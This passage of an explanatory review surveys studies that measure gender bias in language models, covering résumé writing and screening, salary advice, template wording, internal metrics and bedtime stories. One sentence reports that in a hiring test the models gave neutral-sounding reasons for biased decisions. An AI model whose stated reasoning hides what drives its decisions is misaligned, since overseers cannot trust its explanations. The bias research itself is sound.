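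$$\frac{10(-4) + 30(-2) + 70(2) + 90(4)}{200} = +2.$$

The average woman does 2 points better than she would have under a man's name. The same calculation for men gives −2, so the average man does 2 points better than he would have under a woman's name. The model puts the minority who apply for jobs dominated by the other gender at a disadvantage, so an employer who used it would help keep those jobs segregated.

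### A near-zero average across 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?* found this kind of cancellation in current models. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published the study in *PNAS* in November 2026. They had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 per model and occupation. They varied the candidate's gender at random and kept the other conditions the same. To study screening, they then had models score the candidates and recommend salaries. The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report on the study.

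The résumés already differed by gender. Those for women more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to guess the candidate's gender from the remaining words. It was right 81 percent of the time.

The gap between women's and men's scores varied with the share of women in each occupation. Where women held less than 10 percent of the jobs, they scored about 2.7 percent lower than men. Where they held more than 80 percent, they scored higher by about the same amount. The average gap across all 98 occupations was close to zero, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) also reports. If women typically hold 5 percent of the jobs in the first group and 90 percent in the second,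 the gap shifts in women's favor by an average of roughly 0.06 percent of the score for each percentage point increase in their share of jobs. This is only a rough guide, because it uses only the two extremes and the gap may not change evenly between them.

Part of the gap came from the candidate's stated gender, because the models could score the same document differently when the researchers changed only that from female to male. The wording that models had used for women and men also affected the scores. A woman applying for a mostly male job could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model scored it. A test that only swaps the name on a fixed résumé would miss the effect of the wording.

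In a simulation of hiring, women in occupations with less than 10 percent women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. If scores follow a bell curve and half the candidates pass, a gap in scores of only 0.12 standard deviations is enough to produce that difference. If one in ten passes, the gap must be about 0.27.

When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended an average of 1.6 percent less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The gap reached about $186 in occupations where women's and men's actual pay differs most. Differences in the scores almost cancelled out across occupations, so an audit that averaged only the scores would have missed this pay gap. When only a name indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT-5.4 recommended more.

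The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. Giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, according to an expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). That is over seven times the gap the instruction might have been meant to correct. Antipov adds that the overcorrection occurred in every occupation, so women also gained in jobs where they were already ahead. Raising women's scores by the same amount everywhere changes the mean but not the slope.

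Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that earlier studies contradicted each other because opposite biases cancel out in an average. This can explain some of the disagreement, since two audits of the same model could get averages with opposite signs if they used different lists of jobs. But it can't explain all of it, because the models Rozado tested chose women more often in every profession, so no choice of jobs from that list would have produced a preference for men.

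The three studies disagree about which gender models favour on average, but in all of them the gap moved in women's favour as women's share of the occupation rose. Rozado's test found an average preference for women, which was stronger in professions with more women. The Bocconi study found no average preference for either gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most of the models favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs, but women did better in occupations associated with women than in male-dominated ones.

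The pattern also appears outside the United States. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 artificial résumés for six types of occupation in Mexico, then changed only the candidate's name and stated gender. The language model they tested scored women's résumés for truck driver jobs higher when they were changed to men's, and men's résumés for nursing and primary school teaching jobs higher when they were changed to women's.

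There are exceptions. The retrieval models that Wilson and Caliskan tested showed no such pattern, and GPT-3.5 scored women higher both in jobs with few women and in jobs with many. Researchers should therefore measure the slope for each model instead of assuming that it is positive.

### Warmer words and lower pay

Breaking the results down by job doesn't help when the gaps for the same candidate point in different directions. Keita and colleagues' matched-résumé study of November 2026 compared three outputs for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. They gave every version to five models, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and once in the role of a senior expert trained in fairness. In separate requests, each model estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences, without access to its answers to the other requests.

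When the models had to consider the entire profile, the average salary estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. The difference was between $756 and $2,715, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the average for the female version. It favoured men in all six racial and ethnic groups. Keita and colleagues point out that these groups are not six independent confirmations, because the same gendered descriptions appear in all of them.

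The job lists differed much less by gender than they seemed to. Keita and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of titles two lists share by the number of different titles across both. Two lists of five that share two titles score 2/8, or 0.25. The top five titles for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of 0.13 to 0.37, depending on the model and role.

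Models vary their answers even to identical requests, so this isn't clear evidence that they steer women and men into different work. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini and eight résumés, two answers to the same request overlapped by 0.517, and answers for a man and a woman overlapped by 0.527. Gender made no detectable difference in that check, but eight résumés and one model are too few to show whether the same is true of the other models. The clearest difference in the main study was that the models listed a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

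Warm words made up a larger share of the adjectives in the recommendations for women than in those for men, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points. Assertive words made up a larger share in those for men, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. A researcher who measured only warmth and treated it as approval would conclude that the models favoured women.

Much of this difference arose because the models repeated adjectives that the researchers had added to the résumés, warm ones for women and assertive ones for men. When Keita and colleagues removed these adjectives from both recommendations in each pair, the difference in warmth for the ordinary recruiter shrank to between 0 and 1.26 points. It almost disappeared in GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but about 70 percent of it remained in DeepSeek.

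The salary gap could also have come from these descriptions. To find out, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and made two extra versions of each, one with a man's name and the female descriptions and one with a woman's name and the male descriptions. The name came with its matching honorific and pronouns. With all four combinations, the total gap can be split exactly:

$$\text{total gap} = \text{effect of name, honorific and pronouns} + \text{effect of descriptions}.$$

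The table gives each part as a percentage of the average salary for the original female version. A plus sign means that the male name or descriptions raised the estimate, which is the opposite of the usual sign convention for a gender gap. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Model | Role | Name, honorific and pronouns | Descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary recruiter | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
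| DeepSeek | Ordinary recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Ordinary recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Ordinary recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45 (not significant) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47 (not significant) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

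The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. The male name, honorific and pronouns raised it significantly in four, where they account for 32 to 59 percent of the gap. Keita and colleagues summarise this as roughly a third to three fifths. That range leaves out the four cases with no significant effect, so it overstates how much the name, honorific and pronouns usually contribute. Averaged over all eight cases, they raise the estimate by about 0.8 percent, which is about 30 percent of the total gap of 2.6 percent.

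The other 70 percent comes from descriptions that the researchers wrote into the résumés, and some of the phrases, such as "technical lead", might justify a higher salary for anyone. However, the Bocconi study found that models also use different descriptions for women and men when they write résumés themselves. People who rely on a chat assistant for their résumé may therefore submit this kind of wording without having chosen it.

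Most of the models Keita and colleagues tested are old, and one of them, GPT-3.5, is no longer available. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), a study from October, shows that lower pay recommendations for women persist in other models and when only a name signals gender. Its researchers sent 80,000 requests to four models. All four recommended higher salary targets to candidates with men's names, by $5,820 on average. The gap ranged from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 in a Claude model. Without the Claude model, the average would be roughly $2,500, so the study emphasizes the consistent direction of the gap more than its average size.

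By contrast, most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test slightly favoured women. So the split between hiring and pay that earlier studies found in older models still seems to exist, although the two tests used different models and requests. A firm test would need to put both questions to the same current models, using the same résumés.

Combining the outcomes into a single bias score would hide the split. Suppose a model favors women by 0.2 standard deviations in warmth and men by 0.2 in pay. These average to zero only because the calculation treats a standard deviation of warmth as worth the same as a standard deviation of salary, which few applicants would accept. Warmth may not even be an advantage, since a recommendation that calls a candidate kind instead of decisive could hurt her chances of a management job. It is safest to report each outcome in its own units and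 say who would benefit from a higher value.

### Domains with no agreed direction

Gender expectations are harder to identify for conflicts between partners than for most jobs. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions of conflicts in romantic relationships and had them decide between the two people. They varied the names, using lists of women's, men's and gender-neutral names, and included same-gender couples. All the models favored women most often, then people with neutral names, then men. Safety measures reduced the differences.

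A traditional stereotype gives the man authority in a relationship, so Levy and colleagues had reason to expect the models to favor men. The models favored women, and Levy and colleagues concluded that the models tended to avoid that stereotype. They also suggested that the models treat relationships as a female domain, in which case the preference for women follows a different stereotype.

If the models had sided with men, a researcher could have called the result male dominance, or a reversal of the belief that women understand relationships better. A gap in either direction would fit one stereotype and contradict the other. The experiment can show that the models favoured women in these conflicts, which matters if couples ask a chat assistant for advice, but not which belief about women and men caused the preference. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could first ask other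 people whom they expect the model to favour in disputes about feelings and in disputes about money or authority, then compare the model's choices in the two kinds of dispute.

In *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024) compared FBI data with how four 2024 models portrayed people in crime scenarios. For gender, they report that the portrayals deviated from the data by 54 percent. They warn that efforts to reduce bias can over-represent one group.

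That conclusion depends on using the FBI data as the reference point. Suppose official records show that 75 percent of offenders are men, and a model makes half of its fictional offenders women. The model overrepresents women by 25 percentage points compared with the records, but it has no bias compared with an equal split. Someone who objects to the image of men as violent might welcome the model's stories, while someone else might object that they make women look more criminal than they are.

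People broadly agree that men commit more crimes than women, but they disagree about whether a model is biased when its stories depart from official crime records and, if so, against whom. Adding female characters to stories about engineers usually counts as better representation, but adding them to stories about burglars could count as either equality or defamation. A single score for "representation of women" across both kinds of story would combine results that have different meanings. Official records aren't a neutral standard either, because they omit crimes that the authorities didn't record.

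### Fixing the direction before the test

A researcher can avoid some of these disputes by deciding what would count as a stereotyped answer before seeing any of the model's output. For each item, such as a job or a quarrel, independent raters should say which gender people would expect in the role, or whom they would expect a stereotyped judge to favour. For many jobs, the researcher can use ratings like those Kennison and Trofe collected. To test whether a model copies the labour market, the researcher can use employment shares instead of ratings, but must make that choice in advance too.

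The researcher then labels an item only if enough of the raters agree, for instance 80 percent, so a quarrel that splits them evenly gets no label. Agreement at that level is less likely to arise by chance when there are more raters. If five people choose between "woman" and "man" by tossing a coin, at least four of them agree 37.5 percent of the time. With 30 people, the chance that at least 24 agree is about 1 in 700.

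For the labelled items, the average gap in the direction of the stereotype is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gap for item $i$, and $d_i$ is +1 if the stereotype favours women and −1 if it favours men. For the four invented jobs, the labels are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and $S$ is 3 points. The plain mean was 0.

Choosing labels after the results are known can make an unbiased model appear biased. For example, if a model has no bias on 20 items and each gap has a standard error of 1 point, then with labels fixed in advance $S$ is zero on average, with a standard error of 0.22. If an analyst instead finds a plausible stereotype to match each observed gap, every term becomes positive and the average value of $S$ rises to 0.80, more than three and a half times the standard error. This can happen without any dishonesty, because in a domain like relationships some stereotype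 nearly always fits.

Researchers should then report results separately for each outcome and for several groups of jobs, such as those with mostly men, a fairly even mix and mostly women. They should also report the slope on the share of women, with a standard error that reflects how much the gap varies from job to job. For items without a label, they should report a difference without calling it a stereotype. "The model sided with the woman in 58 percent of quarrels" is a useful finding, and the difference may turn out to be unfair, but it isn't evidence that the model follows a particular belief about gender.

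Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the Bocconi study in May 2024. The public entry compares candidates identified to the model as women, candidates identified as men, and candidates whose gender is not identified. It lists two main outcomes, gender differences in the résumés and gender differences in screening. It doesn't include pay or a prediction of how the gap changes with the share of women in a job, though the full analysis plan is not public. Salary recommendations appear in a seminar abstract of the same title from that December, by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024).

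This is no reason to distrust the main result. Labour statistics determine which occupations are mostly male, so the researchers couldn't choose that label to suit their findings. But they had to choose the cutoffs for the groups, and the published ones (below 10 percent women and above 80 percent) are not symmetrical. A slope calculated over all 98 occupations needs no cutoffs, so it is a good check on the group comparison.

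This procedure leaves a lot to the analyst, who chooses the raters, the level of agreement, the groups of jobs and the outcomes. A single average over all items depends on similar choices, even though it looks more objective, and readers can't see them as easily. Whoever lists the jobs decides how much weight the male ones get. In the invented test, adding one such job moved the mean from 0 to −0.8. Choosing to report only hiring also hides any gap in pay.

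Writing the choices down in advance prevents the analyst from adjusting them to the results, though they may still be wrong. Publishing the gap for every item lets critics apply their own labels and recalculate the score. Where several choices are reasonable, the analyst can report how the result changes between them, as Keita and colleagues did with their 48 ways of calculating each salary result. If $S$ is positive with the required agreement set at 70, 80 and 90 percent, the exact threshold hardly matters. If its sign changes between those thresholds, the data don't support a claim about stereotypes.

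The objection is stronger when it concerns the raters themselves. American raters can say what Americans expect of a nurse or a quarrelling husband, but their labels may be wrong for a model that people use in Iran or Japan, even if 30 of them agree. To fix this, researchers need to collect ratings in each place they want to draw conclusions about. Some items will then have opposite labels in different countries, so the same output will count as stereotyped in one country but not in another.

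## Does the score hold when the wording, task or setting changes?

A test only records how a model answered one set of questions, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether to let the model screen applicants or write stories for a school. A score can support such a decision only if it stays roughly the same when the researcher rewords the questions, sets a different task or adds details that a real user would include.

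### The same question in other words

Many tests fill the blanks of a template, such as "[person] is [trait]", with hundreds of words, so fewer than ten templates can produce a huge number of sentences. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of four published tests without changing their meaning, then ran the original and reworded versions on RoBERTa.

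One of the four tests checks whether a program that rates the emotional tone of sentences gives different ratings to sentences about women and men. Seshadri and colleagues changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation", and made 39 similar changes. The test's result changed in 13 of the 40 cases. In 12 of those, the difference between women and men only gained or lost statistical significance, which can happen even when the size of the difference barely changes. In the other, the direction of the difference reversed.

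The results are more worrying for a fill-in-the-blank test that counts how many character traits RoBERTa links more strongly with male words than with female ones.

| Template | Positive traits linked with men | Negative traits linked with men |
|---|---|---|
| "[person] is [trait]" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[person] was [trait]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[person] can be described as [trait]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

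Changing the tense switches RoBERTa from linking most good qualities with women to linking most of them with men. But the two columns rise and fall together. The difference between them, which would show whether RoBERTa favours one gender, never exceeds 5 points. Comparing results under the same wording can cancel out an effect that the wording has on both sides, which is a point in favour of name-swap tests. But the effect doesn't always cancel out. In a third test, which compares how RoBERTa treats sentences with male and female words, changing the sentences from active to passive moved the difference from −0.114 to +0.175.

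Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, tested whether such changes also alter which model looks most biased. They added harmless clauses and adjectives to the Winogender sentences, or replaced a verb with a synonym. The model SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of the model UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when an adjective was added before the occupation. In a separate test of stereotyped inferences, making the verbs negative ("did not buy" for "bought") cut one model's measured bias by about two thirds.

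Selvam and colleagues explain that this happens because Winogender counts every changed answer as gender bias. A program may tend to match "she" with the nearest person, or "he" with whoever received a warning. These tendencies have nothing to do with engineers or nurses, but they add to the score, and a new clause can trigger or suppress them.

Researchers can treat wordings as a random sample, just as they can names. If the gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average gap has a standard error of 0.45 points with five wordings and 0.14 points with 50, the number of templates in OccuGender. An average gap of half a point across five wordings could easily come from the choice of wordings.

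A test can use many prompts but few wordings. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write more than 2 million emails telling applicants, identified only by first name, whether they had got a job. The prompts came from 820 templates, which combined 41 job settings, four statements about the applicant's qualifications and only five phrasings. The names were divided into six groups by race and gender, and the largest gap in acceptance rates between groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

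The statement about qualifications changed the gender gap much more than those totals suggest. When the prompt didn't mention qualifications, women's names led by 1.4 points in Mistral 7B, 3.1 in Llama 2 13B and 4.1 in Llama 2 7B, averaged over the published rates. When it called the applicant "somewhat qualified", the gaps shrank to between −0.4 and +0.2. Mistral's small average hid large gaps that cancelled out. With that phrase, white women's names did 9.9 points worse than white men's, though they had been slightly ahead without it, and Hispanic women's names did 6.0 points better than Hispanic men's.

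### Four ways of asking about a job

Döll and colleagues varied the task rather than just the wording, using the same 45 occupations and four models from 2024 and earlier. They asked each model to fill in a missing pronoun, to choose the likelier of two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, to finish a sentence with a pronoun, and to suggest ten first names. For each method, they fitted a straight line that predicts the share of women in the model's answers from the real share of women in the occupation. The table shows the share each line gives for an occupation in which half the workers are women.

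| Model | Fill in pronoun | Choose a sentence | Finish the sentence | Suggest names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

Döll and colleagues conclude that the method matters more than the model. Switching the method moves a given model's result by 36 to 57 points, compared with only 9 to 19 points for switching the model under a given method. But most of the method's effect comes from one test, the choice between two sentences. Without that test, switching the method moves the result by 4 to 25 points, about as much as switching the model does.

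The name task also showed smaller differences between jobs. For each 10-point rise in women's real share of a job, their share of the answers rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points in the name task, compared with 6.9 to 9.9 points when the models filled in a pronoun or finished a sentence. Döll and colleagues attribute the balance between women's and men's names to the format, because a model that lists ten names in one reply can mix the two. Asking for only one name might show a stronger stereotype.

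All of these models are obsolete, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. Vohra and Ravikiran's side test with reworded instructions suggests they are, but it was about race, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for gender.

### Do internal scores predict behaviour?

Researchers have argued longest over whether intrinsic scores, which are computed from a model's internal representations, predict what the model does. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* compared scores on the word-embedding association test with bias in programs built on the same embeddings. The comparison covered English and Spanish, and the programs either identified whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. Association scores and program bias rose together only in very restricted settings. In many cases they were unrelated, and in some an embedding with a higher association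 score produced a less biased program.

One possible reason is that the scores measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison with word lists taken from the tasks. The correlation with WinoBias was then moderate to high, but there was still little or none with hate speech detection. Even on WinoBias, an embedding with no measured association still led to an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

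Cao and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models of the next generation, mostly variants of BERT and GPT-2, which compute a word's embedding from the sentence around it. Lum and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that intrinsic scores predict task behaviour poorly.

Delobelle and colleagues, in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found no clear link either, and showed that the intrinsic scores can be unstable. To get an embedding for "nurse", researchers often put the word in a sentence that is supposed to add no meaning, such as "There is the nurse" or "The nurse is there". Delobelle and colleagues scored 20 random selections of jobs with several such sentences. If the sentences added nothing, the selections would rank in the same order whichever one was used. Some of the rankings were only weakly related, and a few were closer to opposite. The rankings agreed more when they used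 the embedding of the job word alone instead of one for the whole sentence.

The comparison of intrinsic and task scores covers only five models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the lack of a clear link is weak evidence that the two kinds of score are unrelated.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, got a partly different answer, with an internal score that tracked bias in the model's output much more closely in one task than in another. They trained many copies of RoBERTa, some to resolve pronouns and others to predict occupations from biographies. To reduce bias, they removed names and pronouns from the training data for some copies and added gender-swapped sentences for others. Their internal score measures how easily a second program can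 recover gender from RoBERTa's representations. In the pronoun task, it accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the WinoBias gap across copies. In the occupation task, it accounted for at most 35 percent of the variation in any bias measure. A version of the association test adapted to RoBERTa accounted for less of the variation in both tasks.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that their score did better because it measures something narrower than an association between sets of words, and because they computed it on the same data as the task score. Orgad and Belinkov later tested the effect of the data by recomputing the internal score on a different dataset, and the variation it accounted for fell to 2.5 percent.

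The copies behind the 82 percent also came from only four training recipes. The two recipes that included gender-swapped sentences produced low internal scores and WinoBias gaps of about 2 points, while the other two produced high scores and gaps of about 7. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the effect of adding swapped sentences, which lowers both numbers. It is weak evidence that the internal score could rank unrelated models.

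Internal scores may be more useful as a warning that a correction is superficial. Orgad and colleagues trained one set of occupation programs on data with equal numbers of women and men in each job. The correlation between a job's share of women and the programs' accuracy gap fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained almost as easy to recover from the representations as before. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on the original data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. Most of the bias had stayed in the model and could reappear when the model was put to a new use.

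*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* says that recent research treats bias as a set of measurements that depend on context. This view fits these results better than the older idea that bias is a single quantity every good test should detect.

### From half a sentence to a bedtime story

Name tests record behaviour, so the problem with intrinsic scores may not affect them, but a short test of behaviour can also fail to predict the results of a longer one. Lum and colleagues examined this using tests that all looked at the gender a model gives to people in the 40 WinoBias occupations.

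An early version of the paper used three artificial tests, but the final version, published in 2025, uses one. This test gives the model two words, such as "accountant is", and adds up the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female words that might come next. The paper compares it with three longer tasks: bedtime stories, customer profiles, and short paragraphs for people learning English. All four are scored for neutrality, skew and stereotyping.

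The study tested nine models, but GPT-4 and Mixtral are left out of the main comparison because the necessary probabilities aren't available for them. The remaining seven are three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The table shows how closely their ranking on the short test matches their ranking on each longer task, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
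|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Lum and colleagues also checked whether the short test correctly identified the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, it did so for three of the nine combinations of task and score, the same as expected from guessing. Among all seven models, it never did.

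Seven models are too few to settle the matter. With seven pairs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and a measured 0.57 is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and 0.9. If the nine combinations were independent, guessing at random among seven models would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time. The mixture of signs is better evidence, because most of the correlations should be clearly positive if the short test were a good guide, and four are negative. Still, all nine come from the same seven models in two families. The result is a reason not to assume that the short test predicts the longer ones, which is roughly how Lum and colleagues put it, but it doesn't show that the short test never could.

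Their rule for ranking models is also odd for skew. They treat the lowest score as the least biased, but the score subtracts women from men, so a model that made every character a woman would rank as the least biased.

Results on the longer tasks did not predict each other either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlations were 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. A more realistic test therefore doesn't necessarily generalize better to other tasks. A teacher who wants a model to write exercises for a language class would have to test it on exercises, and Lum and colleagues warn that even their exercise test is no substitute for testing the teacher's actual requests.

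Scores based on longer answers did have the advantage of depending less on wording. When the researchers tried ten wordings of each task on the Llama 2 models, the scores varied most on the short test.

### Replaying real conversations

People rarely ask a chat assistant to finish the words "accountant is", so *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025) used real requests. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took the first message of stored chats and sent it to a model again under different user names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15 percent of chats.

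One message from a public collection asks for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The replies were about engineering 95 percent of the time when the user was called Anthony, but only about half the time when the user was called Ashley.

The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the replies because people would have taken far too long to read so many. GPT-4o was given the message and two replies, but not the name that went with each reply. It rated whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would express a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. Earlier, when the researchers included the names, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the names.

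The score is the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of pairs that reverse the stereotype. The subtraction matters because replies vary by chance. If $p_F$ and $p_M$ are the shares of education replies for women and men, and the rater objects to every mismatch, the score for this message is

$$p_F(1-p_M) - (1-p_F)p_M = p_F - p_M.$$

With rates of 50 and 5 percent, the score is 0.45. If both names got education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would still look stereotyped, but another quarter would look reversed, so the score would be zero.

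Most messages leave much less room for gender. In GPT-4o mini, the average score was a fraction of 1 percent in each of nine domains, including employment, education and health. A score of 0.1 percent would mean that in 1,000 pairs, stereotyped ones outnumber reversed ones by one. Requests for stories scored highest, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six models, did worst. Across 100,000 random chats, Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the replies to women and men. The low average is reassuring about a typical chat, but it combines story requests with many messages in which a name could hardly matter.

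To check the automated rater, the researchers had people judge 50 pairs of replies to public messages. Their ratings correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4o's and agreed on the direction of the difference in 90 percent of cases. Models from other companies did about as well as raters, with a correlation of 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result doesn't depend on using an OpenAI model to rate other OpenAI models. The 50 pairs were a stratified sample, and agreement could be lower in ordinary chats, where most replies barely differ. The check also covers only harmful gender stereotypes. GPT-4o rated the language as simpler for women's names in 53 percent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no difference, but people agreed only weakly with its ratings of simplicity.

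The test doesn't capture differences in how women and men use a model. Ashley and Anthony send the same message, but real users differ in what they ask and how they write, and a model may respond to those differences. The test also covers only the model's first reply.

### Adding an employer to the hiring test

Researchers can make a hiring test more realistic without using private data. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a simple test in which a model reads a résumé and answers yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. The models showed little bias in this test, as earlier researchers had found.

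Karvonen and Marks then added what a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every gap favoured women over men or Black candidates over white ones. The 12-point figure is the largest gap for either race or gender, so it doesn't show the typical gender gap.

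The added details may have created a preference, or they may have moved the cut-off and revealed a preference that already existed. Suppose a model's ratings follow a bell curve and average 0.2 standard deviations higher for women. If it approves 97 percent of candidates, the gap in approvals is about 1.4 percentage points. If a stricter instruction lowers approvals to 50 percent, the same preference produces a gap of 8 points. Asking for numerical scores in both settings would help distinguish the two explanations.

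A model with a near-zero gap under one set of instructions may show a larger one under an employer's own. This applies to the models from 2026 in which Gao and colleagues measured small gaps. In Karvonen and Marks's test, reading the reasoning would not have revealed the bias, because the models' stated reasons sounded neutral even when the decisions were biased.

Karvonen and Marks also found a more direct connection between a model's internal activity and its decisions than the correlation studies did. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they computed the average difference between the model's activity for women and for men. While the model read real résumés, they then set its activity along the direction of that difference to the midpoint between the two. They did the same for race. The gaps between groups always fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. So the model's internal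 activity related to gender probably drives its decisions, even though scores that summarise such activity predict behaviour badly.

### Word counts and readers in children's stories

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for a bedtime story for a daughter or a son. They varied the storyteller (such as a mother, an uncle or a family doctor) and the country the family came from, and collected 62,873 usable stories. The prompts indicate gender through the listener rather than through a name, and the main character's gender may differ from the listener's.

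The researchers counted words from published lists. In stories for sons, words of agency (acting and achieving) were 8.5 percent more frequent, and words of communion (care and connection) were 6.7 percent less frequent. Both differences went in the same direction for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries, though their size varied. The difference in agency was close to zero for families from the Philippines and largest for those from Iran. For 15 of the models, the balance between the two kinds of words went in the same direction in all five repetitions. The sixteenth produced too few usable stories. The researchers used only one wording of the request, so the result could depend on that wording.

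By these standards the score is quite reliable. Whether it measures what a reader would notice is another matter. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, one for a daughter and one for a son, and judged which put more emphasis on each quality. They agreed well with each other. Their judgements correlated with the word counts as follows:

| Quality | Correlation between readers and word counts |
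|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion is clearly above zero. With 50 pairs, the true value for agency could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. A story can contain many words like "brave" and "strong" while its hero waits for rescue, and a word count doesn't capture this. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore describe their main results as differences in vocabulary, not in what the characters do. A language model could not replace the readers because its judgements agreed with theirs only slightly to moderately, with values of 0.18 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was much better in OpenAI's study, but on a different question, so a rater that works for one kind of judgement needs to be checked again for another.

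Muthukumarana and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They could easily read the listener's gender from this activity, but swapping it between daughter and son prompts changed the vocabulary no more than random changes did. This seems to conflict with Karvonen and Marks's success, but they corrected the activity throughout the model, while Muthukumarana and colleagues changed it only at the last piece of the prompt and in one layer at a time.

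### What simple tests are still good for

Simple tests take less work to run. Lum and colleagues' short test needs 40 probability calculations per model, while their three longer tasks need at least 3,600 texts, which someone then has to classify. The probabilities also have no sampling error, so repeating the test on the same model gives the same result.

A simple test is also easier to interpret. An, Acquaye and colleagues deliberately left résumés out of their prompts because every added detail could affect the result. They argue that a model that treats names differently in such a simple prompt might also do so elsewhere, so the test can serve as an early warning, even though they don't expect employers to have a model decide on a first name alone.

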